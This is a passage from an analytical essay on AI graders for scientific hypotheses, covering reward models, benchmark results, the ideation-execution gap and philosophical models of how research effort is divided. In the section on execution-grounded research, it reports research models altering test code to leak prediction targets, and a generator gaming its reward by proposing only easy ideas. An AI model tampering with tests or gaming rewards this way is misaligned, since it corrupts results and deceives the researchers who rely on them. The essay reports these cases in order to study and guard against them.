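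| Yes answers before | Yes answers after | Mean belief before | Mean belief after | Bayesian surprise | Counts as surprising? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.58 | No |
| 8 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 3.16 | Yes |
| 2 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 3.16 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.58 | No |

A grader that scored hypotheses by their support after the test would give its highest score to the one that rose from 0.75 to 0.86. AutoDiscovery gives that hypothesis no credit, because the model had already rated it likely. It gives equal credit for confirming a hypothesis the model had rated unlikely and for refuting one it had rated likely. This is close to Nyrup's view that scientists learn something from a reliable refutation.

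The rewards guide a tree search, in which each new hypothesis branches off from earlier ones. The system chooses where to continue by adding two numbers for each branch:

surprises / visits + C × √(2 log(visits to the parent) / visits).

The first term is the branch's success rate so far, which resembles Laudan's rule of pursuing whichever line of research is solving problems fastest. The second term favours branches the system has seldom tried, which gives new lines a chance before they have a record, and C sets how much this matters. With 500 tests on each of 21 datasets, the method found 5 to 29 per cent more results that surprised the model than the search methods Agarwal and colleagues compared it with. Experts who looked at more than 500 hypotheses were also surprised by about two thirds of those that surprised the model.

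This reward depends on the result of the test, so it can't by itself choose which barley experiment to run, but a grader could estimate the chance of surprise beforehand. The plant laboratory's hypotheses A, B and C have probabilities of 0.9, 0.15 and 0.02. If a decisive test would always settle the model's opinion, their chances of surprise are 10, 15 and 2 per cent. That ranks them B, A, C, the same order as ranking by net value.

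The match is partly luck, because surprise doesn't measure importance or cost. A trivial question with even odds, such as whether a field contains an odd number of plants, would score higher than all three. A bug in the analysis can also produce a very surprising result, so a system that searches for surprises will tend to collect such errors. It should repeat the analysis by a different method before claiming credit for the result.

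### The graders side by side

| Grader | What earns a high score | Support, promise or proxy? |
|---|---|---|
| FlowPIE, by Wang and colleagues | Novelty and feasibility | Promise |
| Night Science, by Kargupta and colleagues | Distance from earlier work, feasibility and relevance | Promise |
| Co-Scientist, by Gottweis and colleagues | Wins against other hypotheses on plausibility, novelty, testability, fit and safety | Support and promise mixed |
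| SciJudge, by Tong and colleagues | Predicted citations | Proxy for impact |
| HypoAgents, by Duan and colleagues | Novelty, relevance and feasibility at first, then agreement with the literature | Promise, then increasingly support |
| AutoDiscovery, by Agarwal and colleagues | A test result that changes the model's mind | Proxy for what people learn |
| IdeaReward, by Xin and colleagues | Resemblance to ideas that reviewers, later authors or synthetic labels favoured | Proxy for overall quality |

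None of these graders reports a separate probability that the hypothesis is true, as the reward model of Bao and colleagues does.

### How often graders pick the better idea

To find out how well such graders judge, Xin and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,056 comparisons. Each idea is a short card with a title, research question, motivation, method and experiment plan. A language model wrote most of the cards from real papers, removing the results and any names that would identify the work. The comparisons come from three sources:

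- **Reviews (1,865 comparisons).** The better idea comes from a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepted, and the worse one from a rejected paper in the same area.
- **Citations (1,091 comparisons).** The papers are on very similar topics and appeared within three months of each other. In each pair, the better one gathers citations at least twice as fast.
- **Expert annotation (100 comparisons).** Two researchers chose between a human idea and a model's idea, or between two models' ideas.

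Most comparisons involve two ideas, so guessing would be right half the time. The 23 existing graders did only a little better. The best on review pairs was Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model given a reviewing prompt, which got 62.8 per cent right. GPT-5.5 got 58.0 per cent. SciJudge was best on citation pairs at 60.6 per cent, far below its score on its own test, perhaps because these papers are more alike and it was trained on abstracts rather than cards. It got only 51.6 per cent of review pairs right, so learning to predict citations gave it almost no ability to predict acceptance.

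General reward models, which developers train to make chatbots helpful and safe, performed close to chance on both kinds of pair. When they compared human ideas with models' ideas, their choices matched the experts' only 8 to 41 per cent of the time. This was mostly because they gave higher scores to text written by language models, so using them to choose hypotheses probably selects for style.

Xin and colleagues trained a reward model on 19,670 further pairs from reviews, citations and synthetic examples. The better of its two versions got 67.8 per cent of review pairs and 72.4 per cent of citation pairs right, ahead of all 23 existing graders. It picked the best of four ideas about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. That is useful for shortening a long list, but a scientist who read only its first choice would usually miss the best idea.

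Part of its lead may come from scoring on a finer scale. Many of the language-model judges had to give whole-number scores, and they often tied on 40 to 60 per cent of pairs. The benchmark gives half a point for a tie. A judge that tied on half the pairs and was right on about 66 per cent of the rest would score 58 per cent overall, the same as GPT-5.5. Asking such judges for finer scores could narrow the gap without training.

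Simple cues explain some of the other scores too. A program that chose whichever card planned to compare against more existing methods was right on 57.0 per cent of review pairs, within a point of GPT-5.5, though it did worse than chance on citation pairs. The trained model does much better than this program, so it has learned more than counting.

The trained reward model also matched the experts' judgement on 98 per cent of comparisons between a human idea and a language model's idea. That figure may be inflated, because some of its training pairs had labelled the human idea as better by default. Xin and colleagues therefore built 60 pairs in which the language model's idea was better, and accuracy fell to 77 per cent. The reward model can evidently identify good ideas from a language model, but it seems to have learned some bias against such ideas.

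### Feasibility, novelty and choosing from seven

Xin and colleagues also tested four separate qualities, with 50 pairs for each. All but one of the existing graders in this test were particularly weak on feasibility, while the trained model did well. The two studies use "feasibility" differently, so this result does not necessarily contradict the correlation of 0.87 in the FlowPIE study. The FlowPIE raters judged whether a typical doctoral student could carry out the project in one or two months. Xin and colleagues took their labels from reviewers' scores for "soundness" or "quality", which concern whether a paper's methods support its claims. A project can be sound and still need many years and expensive equipment. The result shows that most graders predict reviewers' soundness scores poorly, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they can estimate the time and resources a project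 needs.

Xin and colleagues had four graders rate the novelty of 50 ideas taken from published papers. The graders judged 42 to 100 per cent of the ideas to be novel. Searching the literature was of limited help. One grader with web search found the original paper for only 14 per cent of the ideas, and another found it for 48 per cent. A third, which searched a database of papers, found the original for 80 per cent but still gave every idea a high novelty score.

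This is a problem for any reward that depends on novelty. Whether someone has already published an idea is a factual question, and a grader that gets it wrong will reward a generator for rediscovering old work. The last of those graders already had the answer, so better search alone won't fix the problem. A safer design would require the grader to name the closest earlier paper and state what the new idea adds, and would give no credit for novelty if the grader can't. The Night Science reward compares each idea with only one retrieved paper, and the search may miss the most relevant one.

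In the best-of-seven trial, Xin and colleagues had each grader choose one idea for each of 60 topics. Two experts compared the choices independently, then settled disagreements by discussion. Many comparisons were ties, often because both graders had chosen the same idea.

| Trained model compared with | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of wins without ties | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward, a general reward model | 31 | 7 | 22 | 82% | 0.0001 |
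| GLM-5.2, a prompted language model | 22 | 10 | 28 | 69% | 0.050 |
| GPT-5.5, a prompted language model | 19 | 11 | 30 | 63% | 0.20 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the two graders were equally good. Only the win over the general reward model is clearly significant. The result against GLM-5.2 is on the usual borderline of 0.05, and the lead over GPT-5.5 could easily be chance. The experts judged the ideas on paper, and nobody carried out the projects, so the trial can't show whether the chosen ideas would lead to better research.

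### What citations and reviews leave out

A grader trained on citation counts learns from projects that were finished and published. Failed projects are mostly missing from its training data, even though it has to judge untested hypotheses, whose projects may fail.

A grader trained on citations could overrate risky ideas, because failed attempts that go unpublished are missing from its training data. This is the opposite of the fault that critics see in evidence-focused graders. Suppose ten laboratories try a risky idea, and one publishes a paper that gets 100 citations while the other nine publish nothing. Ten others try a safer idea, and eight of them publish papers that get 30 citations each. A grader trained on these papers would value the risky idea at 100 citations and the safer one at 30, although the averages per attempt are 10 and 24.

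Citations also depend on how many people work in a field and what they need. In 1981 few researchers were studying stomach bacteria, which was a reason for a newcomer to study them but would have suggested few early citations. Polywater papers must have looked likely to attract many citations around 1970, though polywater turned out to be ordinary water with impurities.

Reviews cover more of what matters, since reviewers consider whether the question is important and whether the method could answer it. But conference reviewers judge a finished paper, so the label depends on results that the card hides. If two groups had the same plan and only one got it to work, the benchmark might label that group's card good and the other's bad. A model trained on many such labels learns roughly how often a given kind of plan leads to an acceptable paper, among plans that reach submission. That estimate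 partly reflects the plan's chance of success, but also the question's importance, the researchers' competence and the reviewers' tastes.

The cards may also include details that a real proposal would not. One highly rated example says the method would blend two training objectives to keep training stable. Researchers often discover they need such a fix only after the first version has failed. A grader trained on these cards could learn to favor ideas whose problems someone has already solved, and to mark down good ideas that are still at an early stage.

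Xin and colleagues checked whether a paper's outcome is a fair guide to the quality of its idea. Two researchers ranked the cards in 200 comparisons without knowing the papers' outcomes, and their top choice matched the better outcome 84.5 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the labels reflect something people can see in an idea. It doesn't show that the preferred ideas were better uses of time, because the researchers didn't have to weigh the resources each project would need.

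All the papers came from artificial intelligence, where testing an idea often means running code. The same labels would be a worse guide in plant biology, where one test might take six weeks and another six years. In the decision model, a citation forecast is most useful as a rough estimate of how much other scientists would gain if the project succeeded. The probability of success, the value of a negative result and the cost would have to come from other sources.

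## Objections to rewarding promise

People who favor grading hypotheses by evidence can agree that some untested ideas are worth pursuing. They object that graders are bad at identifying those ideas, and that a model that generates hypotheses can learn to imitate the signs of promise more easily than it can learn to have promising ideas. Promise is also harder to check than existing evidence because judging it requires a forecast.

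### Exaggerated gains

Suppose the plant laboratory's generator proposes hypothesis D, that a common soil mineral slightly changes the leaf colour of one barley strain. D has a probability of 0.03, a gain of 5 if true and 0.2 if false, and a test that costs one week. Its net value is

0.03 × 5 + 0.97 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.656,

so the laboratory should not test it. But suppose the proposal claims that the discovery would transform crop science, and the grader accepts a gain of 200. The net value becomes 5.194, and D overtakes hypothesis B, which scores 4.7.

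Exaggerating the probability would help D much less. Even if the grader gave D a probability of 1, its net value would be 5 − 1 = 4, still below B's. Since probability can't exceed 1 and a discovery's importance has no obvious limit, a generator trained on net value can gain more by inflating importance. If it writes 1,000 hypotheses like D and the grader accepts the inflated gain for only 1 per cent of them, ten will still outrank B.

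Language-model judges seem to reward bold claims. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) gave a judge 26 pairs of ideas, each containing an idea that its authors had carried out and a rewrite that nobody had tested. Given only the text, the judge rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and letting it search the literature did not prevent this. Since the rewrites were untested, some may really have been better. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) found that judges consistently rated research questions written by language models as highly novel, while human experts disagreed. The judges favored these questions even more strongly in side-by-side comparisons.

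Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, checked whether the ideas that a language-model judge rated highly anticipated real research. A different model wrote 200 ideas about AI, half of them with access to earlier papers. An idea earned points if it closely matched a paper from the next 30 months, and more points if that paper had many citations or appeared at a leading conference. Of the ideas written with access to papers, 81 per cent matched a later paper, compared with 42 per cent of the others. The judge gave the two groups almost the same overall score, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Within the first group, ideas that the judge rated higher for novelty or expected impact tended to earn fewer points, with correlations of −0.29 and −0.22. In the second group, the judge gave 8.0 to a proposal for a game-theoretic framework that was too broad to match any particular paper.

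The novelty result is weaker than it looks. Most papers stay close to earlier ones, so a novel idea should match fewer of them, and even a perfect judge's novelty scores might correlate negatively with matches. The generator's training data also ran six months into the matching period, so it may have included some of the later papers. The impact result is harder to explain away, because ideas with high expected impact should match highly cited papers more often.

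A defender of promise can reply that the grader doesn't have to use the gain stated in the proposal. It can estimate the gain from the hypothesis alone, and a developer can cap that estimate at what comparable discoveries have been worth. With a cap of 40, D's net value is 0.394, well below B's and also below hypothesis A's 0.9. The cap protects the grader against exaggeration, but it also undervalues some discoveries that really would be worth more than the cap. With the one-week test, hypothesis C, the wild idea about cell biology, was worth 1.49 without the cap, more than A. The cap reduces that to 0.29, less than A.

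### Criteria that a template can satisfy

In *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads new machine-learning papers in two-month batches and proposes hypotheses after each batch. They compared the basic system with an extended version that also labels how the literature has changed, and with a single prompt containing all the papers. A hypothesis counted as a hit if a later paper closely matched it. A language model also scored the hypotheses from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including whether they specified an experiment that could refute them.

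| System | Hit rate | Originality | Falsifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic system | 5.8% | 4.20 | 7.86 |
| Single prompt | 3.0% | 4.77 | 7.71 |
| Extended system | 1.4% | 5.64 | 7.84 |

The hit rates differ by a factor of four, but the falsifiability scores are nearly identical. Tao and colleagues explain that the output template made every hypothesis name a setting, a baseline, an expected result and an evaluation plan, so the scores reflect the template, not how each system chose its hypotheses. A developer who added falsifiability to a reward would have given all three systems almost the same bonus.

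A hypothesis can also have every field filled in and still be hard to refute. One of the hits, matched by a paper 15 months later, predicted that a new framework combining several known methods would make training from human feedback more stable. Its expected results included smoother reward curves and better diversity, with no amounts. If one such framework failed, another might still succeed, so it is hard to see which single experiment would refute the prediction.

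This is a good objection to using falsifiability as a score, but not to requiring it. A template that makes the generator name a baseline gives a scientist something definite to criticise. A requirement that every hypothesis meets can still be a sensible minimum, though it can't help rank them. A stricter grader could look at what the proposed result would rule out. For the barley hypothesis, "sodium in the leaves will change" is enough to fill in the field, but "sodium in the leaves will at least double" rules out more and could easily turn out to be false.

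### When researchers carried out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) provides the best evidence that an idea's judged promise may not last once the idea is carried out. In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea, without saying where it came from. Nineteen ideas came from humans and 24 from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher had three months to carry out the idea and write a four-page paper, and they spent 103 hours each on average. They could change experimental details but not the core method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

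| Average score, from 1 to 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower averages, but those differences were not significant when the researchers counted each idea once. The AI ideas therefore lost their initial lead, but the study does not establish whether they were worse than the human ideas.

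The reviewers' comments suggest a reason for the drop. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and asked how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they could see whether it beat a simple alternative, how much computing it needed, and whether the experiments were sound. Changes to the plans explain little of the drop. In six AI projects, the researchers used automatic scoring instead of a proposed study with human raters, but excluding those projects did not change the conclusions.

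Scores for overall quality before and after were also almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.09 among the AI ideas and 0.16 among the human ones. For excitement about the AI ideas, the correlation was −0.32. These results count against ranking ideas by promise, but the samples are tiny. By the usual approximation, the figures for overall quality are compatible with true correlations as high as 0.33 for AI ideas and 0.57 for human ones. The study therefore doesn't show that early judgements are worthless, but it gives no reason to trust them.

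A defender of promise can reply that reviewers scored the finished paper rather than the decision to try the idea. If every idea in a batch resembled hypothesis B, testing each one could still have been right, even though 85 per cent would fail. *IdeaScientist* (2026) adds that carrying out an idea takes substantial resources, and that the result depends on the implementer's skill as well as the idea's quality. The study covered only ideas about prompting language models, and the model that wrote the AI ideas is far behind those of late 2026, so the gap may be a different size now.

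These replies don't explain why scores fell so far only for the AI ideas. Risky ideas fail for human authors too, and random assignment should have spread skilled researchers fairly evenly between the groups. Most likely, reviewers overrated the AI ideas on paper. Si and colleagues suggest training graders on the outcomes of past experiments, which would at least let them learn from failures. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026), which starts from this gap between ratings on paper and results, uses a panel of outside models to check its scores but does not present the panel as a substitute for experts or experiments.

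### Three ways to overrate an idea

Curtis-Trudel and colleagues describe three ways AI predictions can make an idea look more worth pursuing than it is. These ways correspond roughly to the probabilities, gains and costs in their decision model.

"Spurious plausibility" means that a prediction looks better supported than it is. AlphaFold sometimes assigns a stable shape to part of a protein that has no fixed shape, and gives that shape too high a confidence score. A biologist could then waste months on a mechanism that depends on the false structure. The remedy is to find out how often confident predictions of each kind turn out wrong, and lower the probability assigned to new ones accordingly. This works for proteins because laboratories have determined many structures independently, but less well for a new kind of hypothesis that has no track record.

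An idea has "illusory fertility" when it seems likely to lead to more than it will. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues admit that this risk is more speculative, and cite the execution study as evidence that ideas from language models are less fruitful than experts' ideas. But the study's comparison of the ideas found no significant difference after execution, so it doesn't support a claim that strong. The inflated gain of hypothesis D would be a clearer example. A grader can reduce the risk by counting only the extensions that the proposal derives from the hypothesis, but it would still have to guess which of them matter.

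An "efficiency trap" arises when people pursue something because it is quick. AI researchers, for example, put much effort into raising benchmark scores even when it is unclear whether a higher score reflects the ability they care about. Quick methods can also leave a field worse off later. Some structural biologists worry that good predictions of protein structures will draw effort away from understanding how proteins fold, and that biology will eventually need that understanding.

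Part of the trap comes from leaving out the scientist's time. Suppose a program can produce a prediction with an expected gain of 0.15 in 0.01 weeks of computing. That is a gain of 15 per week, compared with about 2.6 for hypothesis B. But if a scientist needs half a day to read and check each prediction, the total time is closer to 0.1 weeks and the gain per week is only 1.5, which is less than B's. The long-term loss is harder to put into the formula, because nobody knows what an understanding of protein folding will be worth in twenty years.

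### Likely to be pursued or worth pursuing

Khosrowi's *Automating Pursuitworthiness* considers systems that predict discoveries or recommend research, including Google's Co-Scientist. Developers often train and test such systems on the published record. For example, a system might predict whether a future paper will combine two concepts that no paper has combined before. Khosrowi objects that this measures what scientists are likely to do. Scientists may combine two concepts because funders like the topic, or because two well-connected groups know each other. They may fail to combine others only because the right people have never met, in which case a recommendation might do a lot of good.

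Tao and colleagues report a pattern that fits this worry. Hypotheses that followed from several recent papers with similar conclusions matched later work 3.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent for hypotheses prompted by a contradiction between papers. A grader trained on these matches would favour topics on which the field already agrees, which is where Tao and colleagues say one more researcher adds the least. They regard contradictions as a sign of real uncertainty, and advise giving them lower priority unless a researcher is looking for high-risk directions.

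Developers could instead look for links that scientists are unlikely to notice on their own, and some already do. Khosrowi replies that being easy to miss doesn't make a link worth pursuing either. Recommending a link requires a separate standard of what is worthwhile, which developers have not stated. Khosrowi is right, but the objection applies to using popularity as the standard, not to judging pursuit-worthiness. The decision model supplies a standard of what is worthwhile, although someone still has to fill in the values.

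Khosrowi also worries about performativity, in which a prediction can change what it predicts. If an economic model forecasts that a bank will run short of money, customers may withdraw their savings and cause the shortage. Scientists can similarly react to a recommendation by following it or by avoiding a topic they now expect to be crowded.

If a grader influences which topics researchers choose, comparing its recommendations with later papers is not a reliable way to check it. Suppose ten laboratories work on each of two equally valuable topics. The grader recommends one, five laboratories switch to it from the other, and a few years later it has three times as many papers. The recommendation then looks like a good forecast, and retraining the grader on the new papers will strengthen its preference for that topic. Testing the grader on papers from before its release avoids the problem,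 but shows only that it can predict research it did not influence. Khosrowi recommends simulations and experiments. A funder could, for instance, show the grader's scores to a random half of its applicants and compare what the two halves go on to discover.

The choice of goals also involves values. A drug for a rare disease and a faster-growing barley may both be worth pursuing, but evidence can't settle which matters more. Khosrowi doubts that people can simply set the goals and leave the system to find the best route to them, because researchers often discover what they value along the way. Concern about biased algorithms, for example, grew out of research on the algorithms themselves. Scores can also reflect values that nobody chose, and hurried researchers may not look for them. A partial remedy is to publish the gain that the grader assigns to each outcome, so that a farmer and a biologist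 can at least see what they disagree about. Khosrowi leaves more room for graders than Shaw, who doubts that there can be general criteria for pursuit.

Human reviewers and funders have many of the same faults, but Khosrowi argues that automation standardises and spreads them. A reviewer who dislikes research on fungi affects a few grants, while a grader with the same bias could affect every laboratory that uses it. Khosrowi concedes that people can often correct a system in ways that they can't correct a human judge.

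### Five effects on the course of research

Khosrowi distinguishes five effects that a recommending system might have:

- **Acceleration:** scientists make discoveries that they would have made anyway, but sooner.
- **Expansion:** they take up worthwhile projects that they would otherwise have missed.
- **Misdirection:** they take up projects that are not worth pursuing.
- **Foreclosure:** they miss worthwhile projects that they would otherwise have pursued.
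- **Prevention:** they avoid poor projects that they would otherwise have pursued.

Suppose a field has the resources for 100 projects. The invented figures below show which projects it pursues with and without a grader.

| When the field pursues the project | Worthwhile projects | Poor projects |
|---|---|---|
| With or without the grader | 30 | 40 |
| Only with the grader | 15 (expansion) | 15 (misdirection) |
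| Only without the grader | 10 (foreclosure) | 20 (prevention) |

The grader helps, because the field pursues 45 worthwhile projects with it and would have pursued 40 without it. It may also speed up the 70 projects in the first row. But nobody can observe the projects in the bottom row, because they never happen. If the grader had prevented 25 worthwhile projects and only five poor ones, the published record would look the same, even though the field would have lost ten worthwhile projects overall.

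This is a strong reason to compare groups with and without the grader before relying on it, but not a reason to prefer the old way of choosing projects, which also prevents some research. Khosrowi concludes that the evidence needed to judge either way is missing.

### Does grading by evidence avoid the objections?

A grader that scores support is also open to exaggeration, since a generator can invent a study. D would need less exaggeration to overtake B on such a grader. Raising its apparent probability from 0.03 to just over 0.15 would be enough, while overtaking B on net value requires raising its gain from 5 to about 184. But checking the sources can catch an invented study, whereas no search will show that D would not transform crop science. Evidence therefore has an advantage on this objection, which is greatest when the grader checks the sources.

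The execution study is much weaker support for judging hypotheses by evidence. Of its four measures, the effectiveness score given before the experiments is the closest to a judgement of evidential support, because it was a forecast of whether the method would work. For AI ideas, it fell by 1.88 points after the experiments, slightly more than the excitement score did, and its correlation with the later score was only 0.17. Anyone who concludes from the study that graders can't judge promise should also doubt that they can judge how probable an untested idea is. A grader could avoid both judgements by waiting for direct evidence, but then it would reject almost every new idea.

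Spurious plausibility is an error in judging evidence, and it does more damage when evidential support is the whole score. Grading by support also involves value judgments. A laboratory that uses the ranking to decide what to test in effect treats a cure for a disease and a minor variation on a known result as equally valuable.

A grader that rewards promise can help confirm its own judgments, because laboratories that follow its recommendations will cite the hypotheses it favors. An evidence-based grader can also keep a hypothesis from gaining support by discouraging researchers from testing it, but its recommendations can't easily make a false hypothesis look true. Fifteen laboratories could give the fungus hypothesis plenty of citations even if sound experiments showed that the fungus doesn't pump sodium.

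### When results are cheap to check

Several of the objections are much weaker when a program can test the idea. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed ways to train other language models, and an automated system coded and ran the proposals and returned the measured results. An idea gained nothing by sounding important or filling in a template, and there was no gap between judgement and execution because nobody judged the ideas beforehand.

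One task was to improve a small model's accuracy in mathematics within a fixed training time. Ten rounds of search, in which the models built on ideas that had worked, raised accuracy from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent. The best solution from a class of graduate students reached 68.8 per cent. In the other task, the search cut the time to train a small model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though human enthusiasts had already cut it to 2.1 minutes.

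Si and colleagues had much less success when they used the measured result as the reward in reinforcement learning. The average idea improved, but the best one did not. In the task about training time, two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 near the end. Ideas scored zero if their code failed to run, and ideas that came from longer reasoning failed more often, so the generator scored higher by proposing easy ideas. No one had asked it to be cautious or scored its ideas for support, so a reward based purely on results can also drive out ambitious ideas.

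Small-scale tests of ideas also need safeguards against tampering. During early development, the research models several times changed the code in a way that gave the model being trained access to the words it was supposed to predict, and Si and colleagues had to lock that part of the test. They also warn that the best ideas in these small experiments may not work at a larger scale.

Measurement can show that a method saves 16 minutes, but someone still has to judge whether the saving matters. Efficiency traps probably get worse, because a laboratory that can check a thousand small ideas overnight will always have another quick test to run and may keep putting off the six-week barley experiment.

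## Judging one hypothesis or a whole set

If nine laboratories use the same grader and each tests the top-ranked hypothesis, they will all run the same experiment. The first run may be an excellent use of six weeks, but the ninth will probably add little. Whether a hypothesis is worth pursuing therefore depends partly on what other people are pursuing, and a community can do better if some members work on the hypothesis they rank second.

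### Nine agents and two approaches

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess at the structure and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual chemist the better chance of success, so they all use it, and they are "still working on the problem". Although each chemist chose sensibly, the community needed somebody to build models.

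Suppose nine agents, who could be scientists or AI programs, choose between two approaches, at most one of which can work. If n agents use an approach, they succeed with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) for the first approach and 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ) for the second. The first approach's chance of success therefore can't exceed 60 per cent, and each extra agent halves the remaining gap to that limit. Since the approaches can't both succeed, the community's chance of success is the sum of the two probabilities.

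| Agents on the first approach | Agents on the second | Chance that the community succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.599 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.748 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.820 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.853 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.8625 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.853 |
| 0 | 9 | 0.299 |

The ninth agent on the first approach adds about 0.001 to the chance of success, but it would add 0.15 if it were the first to try the second approach.

For approaches that respond to effort in this way, Kitcher gives the best number of agents to put on the first as

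n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k,

where N is the number of agents, p₁ and p₂ are the two limits, and k measures how quickly an approach responds to extra effort. Here k is ln 2, because each agent halves the gap, and the formula gives exactly 5. It follows from the condition that one more agent would add the same amount to either approach, which is Peirce's rule for dividing weeks between problems.

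A lone agent should choose the first approach, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, compared with 15 per cent for the second. With two agents, it makes no difference whether they split up. With nine, at least one should take the second approach unless its limit is below about 0.0023. Ranking the approaches one at a time therefore works for a lone agent but not for a group of nine.

The model assumes the agents know these probabilities and will recognise a right answer. It also treats the approaches as separate, although work on one can help the other. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) points out that Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data made it possible to discover the structure of DNA. Such help is a further reason to divide the work. The paper applies Kitcher's idea to AI agents and argues that they benefit from working in groups at least as much as people do, at a lower cost.

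Theories are harder to model than methods. In Kitcher's simplified version, one of two rival theories is true, and their probabilities are q₁ and q₂. If everyone works on the first theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If enough people work on each, the community gains u₂, a smaller amount, provided that the true theory overcomes its current problems, which has probability p. Dividing the work is then better when

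p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the right-hand side is only 0.02u₁, so dividing the work is almost always better. Fleisher's rough figures for the acid and bacterial theories of ulcers in 1980 are 0.85 and 0.15. With those, the right-hand side is 0.7u₁, and dividing the work is better only if research is quite likely to settle the question. The case for a substantial second group therefore weakens as the evidence becomes more one-sided. However, a single researcher in Perth was a much smaller investment than this version of the model requires.

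### How credit can divide the work

Kitcher also imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize. If an approach succeeds, everyone who used it has the same chance of getting the prize. When all nine chemists use the first approach, each has a chance of about 6.7 per cent, and one who switched alone to the second would have a 15 per cent chance. Chemists keep switching until six are on the first approach and three on the second. Each chemist on the first then has a 9.8 per cent chance and each on the second has 8.8 per cent, and nobody can gain by moving. The community succeeds with probability 0.853, which is nearly the best possible and far better than the high-minded chemists' 0.599.

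The priority rule in science works somewhat like this. It gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that the rule allocates resources among research programmes in a way that benefits society. As Fleisher summarises the argument, the rule encourages researchers to work on less probable theories, because they have a better chance of being first where there are fewer competitors.

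Self-interest can also leave everyone stuck on one approach. Suppose one person alone has only a 3 per cent chance with the second approach, while three people have the full 30 per cent. If all nine are using the first approach, nobody will leave alone, since 3 per cent is worse than the 6.7 per cent each has now. But three people who leave together get 10 per cent each. Kitcher concludes that a community can benefit from laboratory heads who can move a whole team at once.

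The priority rule also has a drawback. Romero objects in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that Kitcher and Strevens rely on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated, and that the rule systematically discourages replication. This matters most for the hypotheses the rule is supposed to help. In the plant laboratory's example, 36 per cent of positive results for hypotheses like B were false, so somebody needed to repeat the test. But the second laboratory to confirm B would get little credit.

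A grader alone doesn't produce even this imperfect division of labour, because it normally gives an approach the same score no matter how many others are using it.

### When results spread too quickly

A community can also abandon a good approach because everyone hears the same bad news. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with network models in 2007 and 2010. In the simpler version, doctors choose between drug A, which they know works half the time, and a new drug B. B actually works 50.1 per cent of the time, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1 or 49.9. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that B is better, and then the same steps repeat:

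1. Doctors whose belief is above 0.5 give B to 1,000 patients, and the others give A to 1,000 patients.
2. All the doctors see their own results and those of their neighbours in the network.
3. They update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem.

Only doctors who use B learn anything about it. If they all switch to A, they get no new evidence about B, and the inquiry ends with the wrong answer.

This can happen easily because the drugs are so similar. B will work for fewer than 500 of 1,000 patients about 46 per cent of the time. Suppose one doctor gets 480 successes. The result multiplies the odds that B is better by

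(0.501/0.499)^(480 − 520) = 0.85,

so a doctor whose belief was 0.52 now has a belief of 0.48 and gives up on B. If all the doctors share their results, everyone sees this one, and without better news from elsewhere, all those with beliefs below 0.54 give up too. If the doctors form a ring and share results only with the person on either side, just three of them see it. The rest keep using B, and their results can later win the others back.

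Zollman found that rings reached the truth more often than fully connected networks, but took longer. The 2010 version lets B have any success rate and gives the same result. In that version, doctors with strong initial beliefs do well even when they share everything, because one bad result doesn't change their minds. But if they are also poorly connected, they may still disagree after 10,000 rounds. It helps if disagreement lasts long enough for a fair test of both options and then ends, which Zollman calls "transient diversity".

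Zollman applied the model to ulcers, treating Palmer's failure to find bacteria as the unlucky result. On this reading, the bacterial theory might have been accepted sooner if fewer doctors had heard of Palmer's result or more had doubted it. This fits the popular account, but Radomski and colleagues found that researchers had abandoned the theory before Palmer's paper. They conclude that the case does not show harm from sharing results widely, and add that other historical examples may be hard to find. The choice was also less simple than the model assumes, because doctors were weighing several possible causes at once, including stress and inherited weaknesses.

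### How far the network result holds

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with many more settings, running each at least 10,000 times. It found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the options are nearly equal, there are few researchers, or each collects little data.

With ten agents each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when B's success rate was 51 per cent, and zero from 52.5 per cent upwards. The advantage disappears because there are far fewer misleading results to spread. B gets fewer than 500 successes in about a quarter of rounds at 51 per cent, but in only about one round in twenty at 52.5 per cent.

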